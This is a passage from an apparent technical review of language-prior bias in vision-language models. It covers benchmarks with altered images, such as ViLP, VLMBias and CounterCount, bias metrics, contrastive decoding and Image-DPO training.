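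VQA-CP isolates the prior better. Without pretraining on captioned images, the free-text version of ALBEF scored 61.4% on VQA v2 and 36.6% on VQA-CP. With the most pretraining, it scored 72.1% and 49.6%. Pretraining added 13 points on VQA-CP, but the drop between the two datasets only shrank from 24.8 points to 22.5. UpDn, a much weaker model, dropped only 9.9 points when combined with CF-VQA, which subtracts a question-only prediction at test time. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that modelling the bias directly helps more than pretraining does, but methods can also score higher on VQA-CP by overcorrecting.

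### Benchmarks that models can pass without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six widely used benchmarks with the images and videos removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Chance explains some of this, since a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. The model received no X-rays, yet on held-out questions it outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many of the benchmark's answers can evidently be predicted from the wording of its questions, as with questions beginning "Do you see a" in VQA v1.

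The instructions given to a blind model also affect its score. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess than when given only the question. Models given only the question often described an image that did not exist. A blind test that asks for a guess can therefore underestimate how many questions a model could answer from the text.

These results show weaknesses in the benchmarks, but a model that can guess an answer without the image may still use the image when given one. To test whether it does, researchers need images for which the guess is wrong.

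### Familiar things with one detail changed

Luo and colleagues built ViLP, a set of 300 questions with three generated images each. One image fits the usual answer and the other two contradict it, for example by showing a ring-shaped soccer ball. Before each question, the prompt states a fact that points to the usual answer. Without images, GPT-4o answered 92% of the usual cases correctly and none of the unusual ones. With images, it answered 66% of the unusual ones correctly, so it used the images in most cases. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 70%, and people scored 98%.

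The stated fact did not mislead every model. When Luo and colleagues removed it, GPT-4o's accuracy on the unusual images fell to 56%. They suggest the fact had helped the model by clarifying what the question was about.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Their benchmark, VLMBias, includes images of dogs with five legs, altered logos and flags, and board games with an extra row. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models scored 100% on unaltered images, but they averaged 17% on altered ones and 2% on animals with an extra leg. About 76% of all their answers on the altered images matched the answer common knowledge would suggest. Vo and colleagues report similar behaviour from GPT-5 and Grok-4.

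The fall from 100% to 17% exaggerates the effect of the prior. A model can get the unaltered images right from memory, so the perfect score does not show that it can count. Some of the altered images are also hard, and people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%.

*CounterCount* avoids most of this difficulty. Its 554 pairs of images mostly involve small numbers, and people scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones. The 16 models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from mid-2026, and 14 open-weight models. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, with 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B did better on the altered images, with 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these tests.

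*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu et al., 2026) strengthened the conflict by reminding the model of the usual fact before asking about the image. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, covers missing or added parts, counts, clothing, common objects and brain scans.

| Benchmark | Models | Ordinary images | Altered images | People, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLP | GPT-4o | 91.0% | 66.2% | 98.3% |
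| VLMBias | Mean of five models from 2025 | 100% | 17.1% | About 45% to 96% |
| PriVE-Bench | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | – |
| PriVE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | – |
| *CounterCount* | Mean of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 97.5% |

The benchmarks differ too much for these rows to show a trend over time, and none of the results covers models released after September 2026. All four benchmarks are also built from cases where the usual answer is wrong. Such cases are rare in everyday use, so the error rates don't show how often a model would give a wrong answer about an ordinary photograph.

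### Overlooking a leg or remembering one

In *CounterCount*, 77% of the wrong answers on altered images gave the usual count. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would have produced a wider spread of wrong numbers. However, a model that overlooks a cat's second tail will also answer "one", so many of these errors could come from poor vision.

Images with parts removed are better evidence than images with parts added. If a dog has three visible legs and the model answers "four", it has counted a leg that isn't there. Models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the images with parts removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

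Other results suggest that the visual encoder often captures the relevant detail. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoders' features, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues found that two open models paid more attention to the altered part when they answered correctly, 35% more in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% more in Gemma 3 4B. For these images, the problem seems to lie largely in how the rest of the model uses the visual features. In UpDn, by contrast, the object detector often missed the relevant object.

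The question's wording is not the main trigger either. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names like "parrot" with general words like "animal", accuracy barely changed. The model apparently recognises the parrot in the picture and answers from the learned association that parrots have two legs. Vo and colleagues raised accuracy from 17% to 38% by removing the background from their images, which fits this account.

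These errors are therefore not language priors in the strict sense of $P(A \mid Q)$. The phrase "this animal" doesn't identify the animal as a parrot, so a question-only model cannot reliably predict the mistake, and a correction based on such a model would miss part of the bias.

### Measuring the pull of the text

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, studied a prior that does come from the text. They gave five open models 2,839 captions with a missing word. In one example, the caption is "Some women are playing ___ on the beach", and the image shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They measured the strength of the prior as

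$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{text})}{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{text}) + P(w^{*} \mid \text{text})},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the model's choice without the image and $w^{*}$ is the correct word. In all five models, a higher score went with more errors.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation partly reflects that captions are easier to complete when the text alone gives the correct word. The score is 0.5 in those cases and approaches 1 when the text strongly favours a wrong word.

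Fang and colleagues also made a narrower, more informative comparison. They asked each model separate questions about the picture, such as whether the women were playing soccer and whether they were playing volleyball, and looked only at captions for which it had answered all of them correctly. Accuracy on the missing word was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when the prior score was at least 0.99, but it never fell below 89%. When these models had recognised the relevant facts, they seldom answered from the prior instead. Fang and colleagues add that stronger models often override the text in simple conflicts like these, which makes the bias harder to observe.

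*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces language prior bias (LPB), a score for single answers. The calculation has four steps.

1. Record the probabilities that the model gives to each answer without the image.
2. Hide different combinations of question tokens and image regions, and measure how close the model's probabilities come to the text-only ones each time.
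3. Give each token or region a Shapley value, which is its average effect on this closeness across all combinations of the others. A positive value means that it pulls the model towards its text-only answer.
4. Average the values over the question tokens ($\bar\phi_T$) and over the image regions ($\bar\phi_V$), and combine the averages:

$$\text{LPB} = \bar\phi_T - \left[\text{softplus}(-\bar\phi_V) - \ln 2\right].$$

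The score is high when the question shifts the model towards the text-only answer and the image does not shift it away. Calculating the values exactly requires far too many runs of the model, so the researchers trained a small network to estimate them. The network takes 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 23 seconds for a standard approximation.

One study tested nine open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on true-or-false statements about images that contradict common sense. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the higher score 83.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.835), compared with 50% by chance. For Qwen3-VL-8B on two benchmarks of ordinary photographs, the figure was only 63% to 64%.

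The higher figure is due in large part to the benchmark's design. Each question has only two options, and common sense favors the wrong one, so a model that follows the text-only answer is usually wrong. The score may well measure reliance on text accurately, but it poorly predicts which answers to ordinary questions are wrong. A high score is also harmless when the text-only answer is right.

### Asking the model to look more carefully

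The simplest correction is to warn the models, as Alzahrani and colleagues did, that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what was visible. The table compares this warning with other corrections that don't change a model's weights.

| Change | Models | Gain on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 16 in *CounterCount* | 4.3 points |
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 16 in *CounterCount* | 4.3 points |
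| Reasoning before answering | Four open models in *CounterCount* | 3.8 points |
| Increasing attention to the parts to count | 14 open models in *CounterCount* | 3.3 points |
| Removing the background | Five in VLMBias | 21.1 points |
| Image tools and code | o4-mini in VLMBias | 1.9 points |

Blurring and increased attention both require someone to mark the right part of the image first. The attention result is also an upper bound, because the researchers tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model.

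Reasoning seems to help only up to a point. On VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Harder images may lead to longer reasoning, so this does not prove that the extra reasoning did harm. When o4-mini had access to tools, it used them on only 30% of the questions.

Sun and colleagues themselves supplied crops and enlarged views of the relevant region. These improved the results of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but the average effect was weak or negative for several open models, so a better view of the evidence does not guarantee that a model will use it.

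### Subtracting what the model would answer without the image

Contrastive decoding corrects the prior with a calculation at each step of the answer. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced the version for images. The model scores every possible next token twice, once with the real image and once with a copy covered in random noise. If *z* stands for the first set of scores and *z′* for the second, the corrected probabilities are

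$$p_{\text{cd}} = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z'\big).$$

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The correction raises the probability of tokens that score high only with the real image, not of tokens that score high with or without it.

Other versions change the input to the second run. *DAMRO* (2024) describes one that omits the image, and *CONCOR* (2026) describes another that keeps the image but adds a misleading prefix to the instruction.

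The method is closely related to the bias product. Raw scores differ from log-probabilities only by a constant, which the softmax cancels, so for each token *j*

$$p_{\text{cd}}(j) \;\propto\; \frac{p_j^{\,1+\alpha}}{(p'_j)^{\alpha}} \;=\; \left(\frac{p_j}{(p'_j)^{\gamma}}\right)^{1+\alpha}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

The outer exponent makes the probabilities more extreme but does not change which token ranks first. Contrastive decoding therefore ranks each token by its probability divided by a power of *p′*, its probability without a proper image. If the second run has no image, *p′* is the model's language prior. By Bayes' rule, dividing by the whole prior (γ = 1) leaves the evidence from the image.

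The bias product trains the main model towards the same quotient, $P(A \mid I, Q)/b(A)$, and learned-mixin trains it towards $P(A \mid I, Q)/b(A)^g$. So γ corresponds to the trust weight *g*, but contrastive decoding divides at test time, while learned-mixin builds the division into the main model's weights.

The table applies this to the sports example. In that example, 80% of the training answers are tennis, and the visual features, which are right 60% of the time, point to skiing. The second run has no image.

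| Correction | γ | Tennis | Skiing | Soccer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 0.5 | 0.33 | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 0.5 | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| Division by the text-only probability | 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The answer changes from tennis to skiing when α reaches about 0.9. γ stays below 1 no matter how large α becomes, so contrastive decoding with this formula never removes the whole prior. LMH's trust weights on VQA-CP were sometimes above 5, which can reverse the prior.

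Full division can favor a token that is improbable even with the image. A token with a probability of 0.2% with the image and 0.0001% without it has a ratio of 2,000, so it would rank above a token with a probability of 90% in both runs, whose ratio is 1. Contrastive decoding with α = 1 would also rank the first token higher. *CONCOR* describes the usual safeguard, which excludes tokens that were improbable with the original image.

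Contrastive decoding does not help a model that ignores the image, because the model's two sets of scores are identical and the subtraction returns the original prediction. It can only amplify visual information that already affects the scores, whereas the bias product can change what a model learns from images.

### Where subtraction fails

The subtraction works as intended only if the second run reveals the prior. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that adding noise to the image does not reveal it. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, reported four uncut fruits in a clean photograph. As the researchers added more noise, its answer changed to three, then two, then none. A prior about fruit is unlikely to produce this sequence, so the noise seems to have made the model overlook objects. The paper concludes that contrastive decoding fails to reduce invented objects because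 it is based on the mistaken assumption that language priors are their main cause.

Noise might still suit the errors in *CounterCount* better than a missing image does. If a parrot remains recognisable under the noise but its legs do not, the second run should favour "two", and the subtraction would weaken that answer. A text-only run asked about "this animal" would have no information that the animal is a parrot. The fruit example suggests that the right amount of noise would be difficult to find.

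*ClearSight* (2025) reports that subtraction also makes answers less coherent, presumably because the language prior helps the model write fluent sentences. Fang and colleagues similarly note that a model that relies less on its language component may lose useful facts along with misleading ones.

The method is also slow because the model must process every step twice. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) adds that the correction acts on one token at a time and does not keep a long answer tied to the image. One-word VQA answers largely avoid this problem.

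### Training with damaged images

Luo and colleagues changed the model itself with Image-DPO, which adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to prefer a good answer to a bad one, but the model can often tell them apart from the text alone. Image-DPO therefore keeps the question and answer the same and changes the image.

The model being trained first helps to create new images and writes questions and answers about them. The researchers then damage each image by blurring it, reducing it to coarse blocks or editing its content. With $I_w$ for the good image and $I_l$ for the damaged one, the loss is

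$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\pi(A \mid Q, I_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid Q, I_w)} - \beta\,\frac{\pi(A \mid Q, I_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid Q, I_l)}\right).$$

Here π is the model's probability for the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from an earlier copy of the model, and β is a scaling factor. If training makes the answer more likely by the same factor for both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at ln 2, about 0.69. The model can lower the loss only by responding differently to the two images.

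The table shows accuracy on the ViLP images that contradict the usual answer.

| Model | Before | After Image-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.7% | 34.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.3% | 38.2% |
| Cambrian-8B | 8.7% | 20.8% |

Cambrian's large gain may have little to do with vision. Before training, it answered 62% of these questions in more than one word despite the instruction to use only one, and many of those longer answers were correct.

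The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are more convincing. Its accuracy on images that fit the usual answer also rose, from 71.3% to 75.0%, so the model had not simply learned to avoid common answers. Ordinary DPO on the same damaged images reached only 31%, which suggests that comparing images matters more than the extra data. The trained model still scored far below GPT-4o's 66%.

A model could also reduce the loss by learning to detect blur and lower its confidence in every answer about a blurred image, without interpreting clear images any better. The wrong-photograph penalty on VQA-CP had a similar weakness. Edits that change an image's content but leave it sharp should make this shortcut harder to learn.

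Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues instead added their LPB score to the training loss as a penalty. They trained eight open models on yes/no questions from VQA v2 and tested them on the images that contradict common sense. Accuracy averaged 4.5 points higher than after the same training without the penalty, and seven of the eight models improved.

This test has the same weakness as VQA-CP. The penalty pushes a model away from its text-only answer, which is usually wrong on this benchmark. A model could therefore score higher by avoiding common-sense answers too often. Accuracy on questions where the common-sense answer is correct would show whether that happened.

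They also used the score to search for better prompts. Qwen3-VL-8B had judged 374 statements wrongly. The search corrected 30% of these judgments, while a fixed neutral prompt corrected 2%. But on a true-or-false question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, and the 30% figure doesn't show how many correct answers the same search would make wrong.

Reinforcement learning can also use a biased model, as in the method for collision videos described earlier. That method targeted a visual shortcut, so its gain does not show how well a similar reward would work against language priors.

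### What learned-mixin would face in a pretrained model

Image-DPO and the LPB penalty both act during training, as learned-mixin does, but neither uses a frozen biased model or a trust weight, so their results are not evidence about learned-mixin. The learned-mixin formula would be easy to apply to current vision-language models. A frozen copy of the model, run without the image, could supply *b* for each token, and the main model's last hidden layer could supply *g*. Unlike contrastive decoding, this would add no computation at test time.

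The trust weight *g* would probably be harder to control in a pretrained model than in UpDn. UpDn starts VQA training with no prior over answers, whereas a pretrained model already has a strong one. Adding the biased model's prediction would then count the prior twice, and *g* could fall towards zero, as it did in the reading-comprehension tests. LMH's entropy penalty would counteract this, but someone would have to choose its strength.

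Free text is also difficult because a text-only model predicts words like "the" almost perfectly, so the combined loss would do little to keep the main model predicting them well. The main model might then write less fluently at test time, when it has to produce whole sentences without the text-only model. Applying the method only to words that depend on the image could avoid this. Lee and Hwang's measurements suggest that such words are easy to find, since the image helped one model far more with "black" than with "the".
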